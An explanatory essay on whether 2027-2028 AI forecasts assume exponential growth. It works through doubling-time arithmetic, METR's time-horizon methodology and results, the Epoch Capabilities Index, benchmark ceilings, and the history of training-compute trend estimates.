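# Does a 2027 or 2028 AI forecast assume exponential progress? What the term requires and how forecasters test it

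## What "exponential" requires of a forecast for 2027 or 2028

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone, such as completing a month of a programmer's work or taking over AI research. Several well-known timelines put such a milestone in 2027 or 2028, and both supporters and critics tend to say they assume exponential progress. In everyday speech, "exponential" can mean little more than "very fast", but in mathematics a quantity grows exponentially only if it multiplies by the same factor over every equal period, so the time it takes to double stays constant.

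No one can check a forecast against that definition unless it specifies a measure of AI ability, a threshold on that measure, a starting level, and a doubling time that stays constant from the starting level to the threshold.

### The curves

Most of the curves that turn up in arguments about AI come out of one equation, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses to model AI systems that help to build their successors:

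dA/dt = k · A^r

Here A is the level of ability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, k is a constant, and r sets how strongly the present level affects the speed. With r = 0, the speed is constant and growth is linear. With r between 0 and 1, the speed keeps rising, so growth is superlinear but slower than exponential. With r = 1, the speed is proportional to the level and growth is exponential. With r above 1, growth is hyperbolic and would reach infinity at a finite date.

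The standard way to tell the curves apart by eye is to plot them on a logarithmic axis, where each step up multiplies the value (1, 10, 100) instead of adding to it. In the table, A₀ is the starting level, T is the doubling time, D is the date at which a hyperbola would reach infinity, K is the ceiling of a logistic curve, and m is the date at which that curve reaches half its ceiling. The other symbols, c, C and p, are constants.

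| Growth | Level at time t | Ordinary axis | Logarithmic axis | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | A₀ + ct | straight line | flattens | lengthens |
| Superlinear but below exponential (here quadratic) | (√A₀ + ct)² | bends upward | flattens | lengthens |
| Exponential | A₀ · 2^(t/T) | bends upward | straight line | constant |
| Superexponential without a final date (here doubly exponential) | A₀^(e^t), with A₀ above 1 | bends upward | bends upward | shrinks |
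| Hyperbolic | C / (D − t)^p | climbs to a vertical wall at D | climbs to the same wall | shrinks to zero at D |
| Logistic | K / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))) | S-shape | straight at first, then flat | constant at first, then lengthens |

"Superexponential" covers every curve whose doubling time shrinks, including many that are not hyperbolic, though people often treat the two terms as synonyms. In Ord's example, a measure grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If the pattern continues, the level grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), which is faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date. Ord also shows that a feedback loop cannot produce infinity in finite time if each generation of AI takes at least some minimum time to build, however large the gain per generation. Forecasters who use hyperbolas usually expect the formula to stop describing reality before D.

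Subtracting a term that slows growth from the exponential equation gives the logistic curve: dA/dt = kA − kA²/K. While A is tiny compared with the ceiling K, that term has little effect and the curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay from May 2026 (a "sigmoid" is an S-curve like this one), gives the example of an epidemic, in which infections multiply while most people are still healthy, then slow as fewer people are left to infect.

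A single process can go through several of these phases. Ord sketches one in which ability grows exponentially while humans do the research, then superexponentially as AI takes over more of it and shortens each cycle, then exponentially again at a faster, machine-driven rate, and finally levels off. A 2027 forecast's claim about the growth law therefore applies only to the next year or two, and someone can accept it while being certain that growth will eventually stop.

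### Doubling time

If a measure stands at A₁ on one date and at A₂ on a later one, the average doubling time between them is

T = time elapsed ÷ log₂(A₂ ÷ A₁)

The logarithm to base 2 counts doublings. A rise from 5 to 20 is two doublings, so if it took ten months the doubling time was five. (In the exponential equation, T = ln 2 ÷ k, or about 0.69 ÷ k.) Turned round, the formula produces dates:

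time to threshold = T × log₂(threshold ÷ starting level)

This works only if T is constant. If each doubling instead takes a fraction q less time than the one before, n doublings take T × (1 − (1 − q)^n) ÷ q, where T is now the length of the first doubling. Even infinitely many doublings take no longer than T ÷ q. With a first doubling of 3.6 months and q = 10%, the formula reaches infinity after 36 months, so the growth is hyperbolic rather than exponential.

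### Two yardsticks

Many of these forecasts are based on a measure called the time horizon. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, takes a suite of more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and estimates how long each takes a human expert, mostly by paying experts to do it. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to the agent's chance of success against the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long an agent can work alone, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. The human times are those of a capable newcomer, since the tasks require no knowledge of a particular company or project. METR warns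 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the present tasks. When it released the current suite in January, METR (2026) counted 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and had timed people on only five of them.

The other yardstick is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for a model's general ability that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks, meaning standard tests for AI. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

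expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models whose ability is close to its difficulty. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI fits all the Cs, Ds and αs together, so it can compare models that never took the same test. The scale has arbitrary units and no maximum, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, set at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, set at 150. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, meaning that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it.

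### Exponential on which scale?

The logarithm of an exponential is a straight line, log A(t) = log A₀ + kt, so the same progress can look exponential or linear depending on the scale. For example, chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the usual rating for players. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength in terms of winning odds, and, as Ord points out, the same programs have improved exponentially in those odds.

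The two measures of AI progress are related in much the same way. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose linearly, by 14 points a year, after the first "reasoning" models (models trained to work through a problem in steps before answering) appeared in September 2024. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year is about 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months, so the same models' progress is linear on the ECI and exponential on the time horizon.

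Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that calling AI ability itself exponential requires a scale with a true zero and equal units. Temperature in kelvins meets this standard, but 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C because the Celsius scale has no true zero. In Lewis's view, no measure of AI ability qualifies. Even the equal spacing of the ECI comes from the formula Epoch AI chose for turning scores into points. If hours were the true scale, the update from Claude Opus 4.5, with a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, to Opus 4.6, with 719, would add 426 minutes, a larger advance than all progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

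That is a strong argument against the unqualified claim that "AI is improving exponentially". It is much weaker against a forecast stated in hours, because we can check whether a model's horizon passes 167 hours by a given date, regardless of how hours relate to intelligence.

If a quantity reaches infinity on some date, its logarithm reaches infinity on the same date. Hyperbolic growth is therefore recognisable on either scale, whereas taking logarithms can change whether growth counts as exponential or superexponential.

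Tests with scores from 0 to 100% raise a cruder problem. A score of 30% has room for fewer than two doublings. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, an essay from March 2026, goes through four charts on which the management professor Ethan Mollick had drawn exponential curves:

- On GDPval, which rates AI work against that of human experts, the curve doubled every 237 days and stood at 87% on 5 March, so it was due to pass 100% around 21 April.
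- The curve for Pencil Puzzle Bench, a collection of puzzles, was also due to hit the ceiling in April.
- On Humanity's Last Exam, where no model had yet reached 40%, the impossible moment would come in early 2027.
- On the science test GPQA Diamond scores had already climbed from about 12% to 94%, and the latest eight models all fell below the curve.

The essay is right that none of these scores could keep growing exponentially, but it doesn't follow, as the essay concludes, that AI itself is improving along a logistic curve and will slow down. The ceiling is a property of the test, and it disappears when the scores are written as odds, so that 50% becomes 1 to 1, 90% becomes 9 to 1 and 99% becomes 99 to 1. If a score follows a logistic curve up to 100%, its odds grow exponentially the whole way, since p/(1 − p) = e^(k(t − m)). Whether the odds or the percentage better reflects ability is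 Lewis's question again, and the data cannot settle it.

### Exponential inputs, linear gains

A different argument for calling AI progress linear starts from its inputs. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), breaks their growth into three factors. Computing power per dollar has risen about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms 3-fold. Their product is 11.25, which the report rounds down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute". This growth is exponential, but how much progress it produces depends on the returns to effective compute.

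Suppose effective compute starts at C₀ and grows tenfold each year. If ability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, each tenfold increase adds the same amount a, so ability after t years is a·log₁₀C₀ + a·t, which grows linearly. If ability is instead proportional to some power b of effective compute, it grows as 10^(bt), which is exponential. Genewein and colleagues think it is impossible to say definitively how ability scales with compute, and allow for "anything in-between".

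Commentators who call AI progress linear assume logarithmic returns. They often point out, correctly, that strongly diminishing returns are not the same as a plateau. If spending on hardware stopped growing but chips and algorithms kept improving at the rates above, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year. With logarithmic returns, progress would then continue at about three-fifths of its former speed.

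But that argument depends on the scale used to measure "ability." Benchmark points and ECI points do tend to rise with the logarithm of resources, while the time horizon of the same models keeps doubling. Progress can therefore be linear in ECI and exponential in hours at the same time.

Whether a forecaster works in hours or log-hours doesn't affect the forecast date, provided they stick to one scale. An exponential in hours reaches 167 on the same day that the equivalent straight line in log-hours reaches log 167. The date changes if the forecaster takes a trend that is straight on one scale and extends it as a straight line on the other.

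### Counting doublings to a date

A date alone does not imply any particular growth law. If AI's time horizon was 16 hours in March 2026 and is forecast to reach one working month by December 2027, it could get there through a steady gain of 7.2 hours a month, a constant doubling time of 6.2 months, or any number of hyperbolas and logistic curves that pass through the same two points. Telling these paths apart requires knowing how the horizon behaved before March 2026 and what the forecaster assumes about the months in between.

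A realistic starting point is a time horizon of 16 hours in March 2026, roughly METR's estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. For the thresholds, *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, counts a working week as 40 hours, a working month as 167 and a working year as 2,000. Two estimates of the doubling time are in use, 7 months (METR's original estimate for models since 2019) and 3.6 months (based only on recent models).

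A working month is 167 hours, which is 10.4 times the starting level of 16 hours, or 3.4 doublings. That takes twelve months if each doubling takes 3.6 months, and nearly twenty-four if each takes 7 months. A working year is 125 times the starting level, or 7 doublings. The table also includes two other assumptions. In one, the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The other is a straight line from about 5 hours in November 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5) through 16 hours in March 2026, a gain of 2.75 hours a month.

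| Threshold | Doublings needed | 3.6 months each | 7 months each | 3.6 months, then 10% shorter each time | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 1.3 | August 2026 | December 2026 | August 2026 | late 2026 |
| Working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | March 2027 | early 2028 | early 2027 | late 2030 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | April 2028 | 2030 | autumn 2027 | about 2086 |

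In the first row, a straight line and a 7-month doubling time give nearly the same date, so a 40-hour horizon at the end of 2026 would be consistent with both. METR's present tasks could not reliably measure a horizon that long anyway. By the third row, the two dates differ by more than half a century. The shrinking doubling time makes no visible difference over one or two doublings, but over seven it brings the date forward by half a year.

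An exponential with a doubling time of 2.4 months fits the same two readings as well as the straight line does, and it would have reached the working month by November 2026. Two readings taken four months apart can support almost any forecast, so the doubling time has to come from a longer run of models.

Of the forecast's inputs, the starting level affects the date least. Starting from 12 hours instead of 16 delays the date by four-tenths of a doubling, or between six weeks and three months. An error in the doubling time is multiplied by the number of doublings. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites METR's figure for models since 2023 as 131 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 107 to 161. Over the seven doublings needed to reach a working year, that interval alone produces dates from spring 2028 to spring 2029.

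The threshold can matter just as much. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, starts from a 12-hour horizon in early 2026 and a doubling time of about 7 months, and predicts that AI will manage a week's work in 2028, a month's in 2029 and a year's in 2031. Those dates follow if every hour counts, so that a week is 168 hours. If only working hours count, the same exponential trend gives early 2027, spring 2028 and mid-2030.

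A forecast is exponential if its date can be reached with a constant doubling time measured on existing models, and superexponential if the doubling time must shrink along the way. The test is to divide the months available by the number of doublings required and compare the result with measured doubling times. Going from 16 hours in March 2026 to a working month by the end of 2027 requires a doubling time of 6.2 months. The recent estimate is easily fast enough for that, so the forecast is exponential by that measure, but the 7-month estimate is slightly too slow. Reaching a working year by the end of 2028 requires a doubling time of 4.7 months. Reaching it by the end of 2027 requires 3.0 months, which is faster than either estimate, so anyone who predicts it is assuming a speed-up, either sudden or gradual.

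Some milestones are defined in a way that rules out purely exponential growth. METR (2026), in a January note on the limits of its own measure, finds it plausible that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do whatever people can, would have an infinite time horizon, since no task would be too long for it. Growth with a constant doubling time never reaches infinity, so a forecaster who defines the milestone that way has to assume superexponential growth at some stage. Ord doubts that the definition captures much, because an infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's suite, and a system could have that and still lack human abilities that the suite doesn't test, such as learning continually or from few examples.

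## METR's 2025 study: how a doubling time is estimated

METR's 7-month doubling time comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025). The paper introduced the time horizon, measured it for models going back to GPT-2 (2019), and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the results. METR still uses this method, but the paper's numbers are out of date. METR's 2026 update, which used longer tasks and newer models, found a much faster pace since 2024, as discussed in *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the update.

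The study set out to measure many years of AI progress on one scale. Most benchmarks cover a narrow range of difficulty, so models go from failing nearly everything to passing nearly everything, and the test stops being informative. Co-author David Rein explained in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that comparing a 2017 model with a 2025 model used to mean comparing two different tests by feel. The study puts both models on the same scale by using the time humans take to complete each task.

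### The tasks and the human times

The 170 tasks came from three sources:

- METR wrote 66 "software atomic actions", single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. In one of them, the model has to pick the file most likely to contain a password from a list of four names.
- Another 97 came from HCAST, METR's collection of problems in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. They take from one minute to about 30 hours. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and a 56-minute one is to write a script that converts data between formats, working out the rules from examples.
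- The last 7 came from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended research problems in machine learning, each with a length of eight hours.

GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed every task that takes a person more than a minute, so the study could not estimate time horizons from before 2023 without the very short tasks, the atomic actions. The study has few tasks that take between about 15 seconds and 4 minutes, though, and the fitted trend crosses that range between mid-2020 and late 2022, so the measurements are weakest in the middle of the period.

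To time the HCAST tasks, METR hired professionals with an average of about five years of experience. They worked in the same computer environment as the AI agents while METR recorded their screens. METR paid them bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. METR's own staff timed the atomic actions. The study used more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours.

METR measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, whereas the ordinary average would be 2.5. METR uses the geometric mean because one very slow person raises it less than the ordinary average. For 21 of the HCAST tasks, METR had no usable timing and estimated the length. For RE-Bench, it instead fixed the time at eight hours and set the pass mark at the average score of people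 who had worked for about that long.

METR excluded failed human attempts, partly because many people failed for reasons that wouldn't apply to an AI, such as boredom. Counting only the people who finished probably makes the hardest tasks look too short, and Kwa and colleagues think it may have led them to underestimate the pace of improvement. They also calculated a time horizon for the professionals themselves. It was 1.5 hours, although one would expect about eight, the most METR paid them to spend on a task. Kwa and colleagues attribute the gap to the pay scheme, which rewarded giving up early and moving on to an easier task.

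AXRP interviewer Daniel Filan raised a more basic problem. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes a couple of minutes for people who know how, and solving a simple differential equation may take about as long. METR's definition therefore treats the two tasks as equally long, even though far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein replied that leaving out expertise is deliberate, because the horizon should capture something closer to the number of actions a task requires. He said other benchmarks already test knowledge that few people have, and models do very well on them while failing at fairly ordinary errands with many steps.

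### From passes and failures to a horizon

Each AI agent could run Python code and shell commands, and made about eight attempts at each task. METR counted every attempt as a pass or a failure, then fitted a logistic curve for each model:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 1/2. Epoch AI uses the same kind of curve for the ECI, but it estimates a benchmark's difficulty from AI scores, while METR bases a task's difficulty on human time.

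The formula is easier to follow in odds: the odds of success are (h/t)^β. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15, which implies a β of almost exactly 1. So each doubling of the task's length halves the model's odds. They are 1 to 1 at 59 minutes, 4 to 1 (80%) at a quarter of that, and 1 to 4 (20%) at about four hours. For any success rate p, the horizon is

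h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

METR groups tasks that are close variants of each other, such as crosswords of different sizes, into families. To keep large families from dominating the fit, it gives each task a weight of 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family.

Because only two numbers describe the whole curve, better results on short tasks can lower a model's 50% horizon. In a March 2026 analysis, METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, and the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, so it dropped to 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

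This method assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. They usually were in the 2025 data, where the correlation between the logarithm of human time and the models' average failure rate was 0.91. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) also found that human time tracks difficulty for AI well overall, though the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes.

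### From horizons to a doubling time

The next step is an ordinary linear regression of the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon on its release date:

ln(horizon) = a + b × date

With dates in days, the slope b was about 0.00327, which means the horizon grew by about a third of a percent a day. A doubling adds ln 2, or 0.693, to the logarithm of the horizon, so the doubling time was 0.693 ÷ 0.00327 = 212 days, or 7 months. Over a year the logarithm rose by 365 × 0.00327 = 1.19, which multiplied the horizon by e^1.19, or 3.3.

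The 80% horizon doubled every 213 days, practically the same as the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon was about five times shorter than the 50% horizon across models, and four times shorter for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) converts that fourfold gap into a delay of two doublings, or 14 months, after which AI should succeed 80% of the time at whatever it can do half the time today. A forecaster who demands higher reliability therefore gets a later date from the same exponential. The agreement between the two doubling times is weaker evidence than it looks, because both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve.

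Kwa and colleagues used a bootstrap to estimate how much the slope would change with a different set of tasks. A bootstrap treats the data at hand as a stand-in for all the data one might have collected. They drew task families at random, with replacement, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all. Then they drew tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks, recalculated every horizon, and fitted the line again. After 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the doubling times ran from 171 to 249 days.

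That interval is narrow compared with the uncertainty about any one model's horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 later scored a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In METR's January 2026 note on the measure's limits, lead author Thomas Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The slope is more certain because the models share errors. If a random draw contains unusually hard tasks, every model's horizon shrinks by a similar factor, so the line moves down with little change in slope.

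The 171-to-249-day interval does not include uncertainty about which models happened to exist, because Kwa and colleagues resampled the models only in a separate sensitivity analysis. *The Customer Is the Builder*, which fits the same kind of line to later data, resamples models but leaves out the uncertainty from METR's choice of tasks. The two kinds of interval can't be compared directly, and neither accounts for a possible change in the growth law.

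### What could shift the estimate

Most of the checks barely affected the slope. The researchers tried different weightings, used only the best or the worst human time for each task, removed RE-Bench, and replaced release dates with estimated training dates. They also multiplied the task lengths by random errors as large as the differences they saw between people. Giving partial credit raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon to nearly two hours and made the trend steeper, probably too steep, because the tasks that offered partial credit were mainly long ones.

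An error that affects all tasks equally hardly matters. METR's announcement of the study, also called *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), notes that even if every horizon were wrong by a factor of ten, forecast dates would move by only about two years. (Ten times is 3.3 doublings, at 7 months each.)

Errors that vary with task length are more serious, as the study's comparison with SWE-bench Verified shows. That benchmark consists of real repairs to open-source software, and people roughly estimated how long each would take an engineer who already knew the code. From Claude 3 Opus to OpenAI's o1, both released in 2024, the horizon rose from 6.4 to 39 minutes on METR's tasks, which is 2.6 doublings. On SWE-bench Verified it rose from 50 seconds to 51 minutes, almost 6 doublings. METR suspected the estimates for easy repairs. It had counted the "under 15 minutes" group as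 taking 3.9 minutes, but when its professionals did four of those repairs, their geometric mean time was 33 minutes. Underestimating the short tasks lowers the horizons of weaker models more than those of stronger ones, which makes progress look faster.

The same thing could happen at the top of METR's scale, where most of the lengths are guesses. METR's March 2026 analysis found that a fifth of the estimated lengths were off by more than a factor of four. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which frontier models made their progress in 2025. Kwa accepts that a systematic error in the long tasks could distort the measured acceleration. I expect such an error to matter much less for the six-year slope, which covers task lengths that differ by a factor of about 10,000.

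### The faster pace in 2024 and the dates it implies

The doubling time depends heavily on which years go into the fit. In a first, exploratory analysis, Kwa and colleagues used only models from 2023 and 2024 and only the longer tasks. The horizon doubled about every six months over the two years, but about every three months in 2024 alone. They decided that no extrapolation from such unstable results would be robust, so they wrote the short atomic actions to extend the record back to 2019.

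| Data | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| All tasks, 2019–2025, 50% horizon | 212 days |
| All tasks, 2019–2025, 80% horizon | 213 days |
| HCAST and RE-Bench only, 2023–2025 | 191 days |
| All tasks, 2024 models only | 104 days |
| SWE-bench Verified, late 2023 to 2024 | about 70 days |

The 191-day trend, extended backwards, came close to the older models' horizons, which Kwa and colleagues took as support for the long-run figure. They found the faster growth in 2024 hard to distinguish from noise, although it still appeared when the method was changed, for example to give partial credit.

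METR chose a working month as the task length for its forecast, partly because a new employee often needs about that long to become useful. Reaching it from o1's 39 minutes takes 8 doublings. The six-year trend puts the month-long horizon in late 2029, with an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031. On the 2024–2025 trend, it arrives about two and a half years sooner, and half of the simulated dates fall in 2027 or early 2028. The paper can therefore yield either a 2027 or a 2029 forecast. Both assume exponential progress, but they use doubling times estimated from different years.

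Later models have fit the faster trend better. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes in February 2025, the time horizon would reach 3.6 hours by March 2026 if it doubled every 212 days, and about 14 hours if it doubled every 104 days. METR estimated roughly 16 hours for the early Claude Mythos Preview, though it used a revised set of tasks and the estimate is at the limit of what those tasks can measure.

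Kwa and colleagues expected the growth rate to change, but their interval of about two years does not account for this. They thought training models to act as agents would probably speed up growth, though the gain might be a one-off. They expected limits on computing power to slow growth somewhat. They also thought that once horizons reached tens of hours, AI would probably take over a substantial part of AI research and shorten the remaining time to a month-long horizon.

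### Linear, exponential or hyperbolic?

In an appendix, the paper compares an exponential with a straight line and a hyperbola, all fitted to the horizons since 2019. The exponential fits very well, with an R² that varies with the data and method but is always at least 0.96. (R² is the share of the variation that a fitted curve accounts for, so an R² of 1 would mean that every model lies exactly on the curve.) The other two fit poorly, though the paper shows this only on a chart and gives no numbers for them.

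A straight line fits the data poorly. A line from GPT-2's horizon of a few seconds in early 2019 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes in early 2025 rises by about 10 minutes a year, which would give a horizon of about 47 minutes in November 2023. The version of GPT-4 released that month had a horizon of 8.6 minutes. An exponential curve between the same endpoints gives 9 to 14 minutes, depending on whether GPT-2's horizon is set at half a second or three seconds.

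The case against the hyperbola is weaker. The formula C / (D − t)^p can approximate an exponential arbitrarily closely if D is distant enough and p is large enough, so a poor fit for one hyperbola doesn't rule out all of them. The researchers also considered a double exponential, which includes the ordinary exponential as a special case, so it never fits worse. They rejected it because, with only 11 frontier models, extra parameters would be more likely to fit noise than to improve the forecast. That is a sensible reason to forecast with the simpler curve, but it doesn't show that the doubling time was constant.

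They did not use a logistic curve for a similar reason. The data show no sign of slowing, so they can't be used to estimate the curve's ceiling. On its current page, METR calls the logistic "a poor fit" for this reason. That overstates the point, because a logistic with a ceiling far above the current data would fit about as well as the exponential.

### Why a high R² doesn't mean a constant doubling time

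Suppose a company releases a model every six months from the start of 2019 to the start of 2025. The models' time horizon doubles every 8 months for the first five years and every 4 months in the final year. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these 13 horizons has an R² of 0.99 and gives a doubling time of 7.3 months, which is wrong for both periods.

R² compares the line's errors with the total variation in the data. The horizon rises by 10.5 doublings over the six years, and the line is always within one doubling of the data, so even a twofold change of pace barely lowers R². That change matters much more to the forecast. Eight more doublings take 4.9 years at a doubling time of 7.3 months, but 2.7 years at 4 months.

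METR's data were sparser than this example's. Of the 11 frontier models, three came out before 2023, two in 2023 and six in 2024 or early 2025. The three oldest account for most of the period the line covers, and three points are too few to detect a change of pace between 2019 and 2022. The six newest cover slightly less than a year. Kwa and colleagues recommended that, if the faster growth continued, later work use change-point analysis, which tests whether a line with a bend fits significantly better than a straight one.

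### What a horizon leaves out

When the paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference later in 2025, the word "Software" had been added to its title, making it *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR has since applied the method to other fields and found similar exponential trends, but with very different horizon lengths. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, while those for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. A forecast date for a month-long horizon in software therefore does not apply to office work, even if both horizons grow at the same rate.

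Within software, the time a task takes depends heavily on how well the person knows the code. METR took five real issues from its own code and compared outside contractors with the staff who maintained it. The contractors took 5 to 18 times longer. The AI agents' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times, but not those predicted from the maintainers' times. A maintainer took less than five minutes to resolve one issue, which involved writing simple comments in ten files, but the agents failed it in all 30 attempts. An AI with an eight-hour horizon may therefore be unable to do what an experienced employee does in one hour.

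The tasks are also tidier than most work. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that make real tasks messy, such as changing surroundings, unclear scoring or a need to coordinate with others in real time. The HCAST and RE-Bench tasks had an average of 3.2 of these features and at most 8, whereas writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Each extra feature lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points relative to what the task's length predicted. But on tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points from the start of 2023 in both the messier and the cleaner half. This suggests that messiness lowers the time horizon without slowing its growth, at least over the range METR tested.

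Even on METR's own tasks, the 50% success rate that defines a horizon is an average across tasks. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also measures the length of a single task rather than the total quantity of work. METR counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could split them up. In a long task, each step depends on the last, such as when debugging a complex system in which every repair exposes a new fault.

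That definition is harder to apply to the task lengths that matter most to forecasts. Most months-long human projects involve other people, but none of METR's tasks do. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project if it got a manager's usual feedback, or could do the whole project independently, and concludes that there is no right answer based on the current tasks.

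## Training compute: how long a series must be before its shape shows

METR's 2025 doubling time comes from 11 frontier models. The record of training compute, the amount of calculation used to train an AI model, is far longer and covers hundreds of models going back to the 1950s. Training compute is an input to AI, not a measure of what AI can do, but the same statistics apply, and the record shows what happens to an estimated doubling time as more years of data come in.

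Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Developers often don't publish the total, so outsiders estimate it in one of two ways. The first is to count the operations per training example and multiply by the number of examples. The second is to multiply the number of chips by their speed, the training time and the share of the chips' capacity that the run probably used. For AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, the two estimates agree to within 10%, at about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

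### From 3.4 months to about six

In 2018, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* drew attention to the growth in training compute. It covered 15 well-known systems that had used a lot of compute for their time, and found a 300,000-fold increase between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, the Go program DeepMind published in October 2017. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) gave the doubling time as 3.5 months, and OpenAI later gave it as 3.4. For 1959 to 2012, OpenAI found a doubling time of about two years. OpenAI warned that past trends could not show how long the fast growth would last, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the growth would stop soon.

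The fast growth stopped almost at once. Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, counted less than one doubling in the compute of the largest training runs between 2018 and 2021, against about ten in the three years before. A model would have needed about 100 times the compute of GPT-3 to stay on OpenAI's trend line. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, also judged that the 2018 rate could not last. Both were right about the 3.4-month doubling time. But growth resumed after Lyzhov's three flat years. Google's PaLM used 8 times as much compute as GPT-3 in April 2022, and GPT-4 used nearly 70 times as much in March 2023, so a forecast that extended the flat years would soon have been wrong too.

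Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected 123 systems and found a doubling time of 5.6 months from 2010 to 2022, with a 95% interval from 5.0 to 6.2. When they restricted their data to roughly OpenAI's period, they got 3.7 months, so most of the disagreement with OpenAI came from the choice of years. They suggest that either a single trend slowed after 2017, or a separate group of models trained with far more compute, starting with AlphaGo in late 2015, split off from the rest and OpenAI fitted one line through both groups. They prefer the second explanation, partly because it better fits what happened after 2017.

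Training compute for the seven largest models in the dataset from late 2015 to the end of 2017 doubled every 3.0 months, with an R² of 0.95. Over the next four years, compute for the large models doubled every 8.7 months, a slowdown that could not be seen in the close fit to the first two years.

### Epoch AI's tests for a bend

By May 2024, Epoch AI had training compute estimates for 333 notable models released since 2010. It counts a model as notable if it was highly cited, widely used, historically important or the best on a recognised benchmark. The compute used to train these models grew 4.1-fold a year (90% interval 3.7 to 4.6), doubling about every 5.9 months. For models among the ten largest at release, it grew 5.3-fold a year over the whole period. Epoch AI summarises the various trends as growth of 4 to 5 times a year, or a doubling time of 5.2 to 6 months.

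It then asked whether another curve fits better than an exponential, and tried three: an exponential that changes pace once, an exponential that also jumps at the break, and a hyperbola. It compared them by the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = k · ln n − 2 · ln L

where k is the number of parameters, n the number of models and L the likelihood of the data under the fitted curve. A lower BIC is better, and with 333 models each extra parameter costs 5.8 points. Epoch AI also repeated the comparison on 1,000 random resamples of the data. The table gives each curve's BIC relative to the simple exponential, and the share of resamples in which it beat the exponential. The columns for the ten largest leave out two Go programs, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master.

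| Curve | All notable models: BIC | Resamples won | Ten largest at release: BIC | Resamples won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One change of pace | +6.2 | 42% | −20.9 | 100% |
| A jump and a change of pace | +9.5 | 46% | −19.2 | 100% |
| Hyperbola | +2.7 | 24% | +39.1 | 0% |

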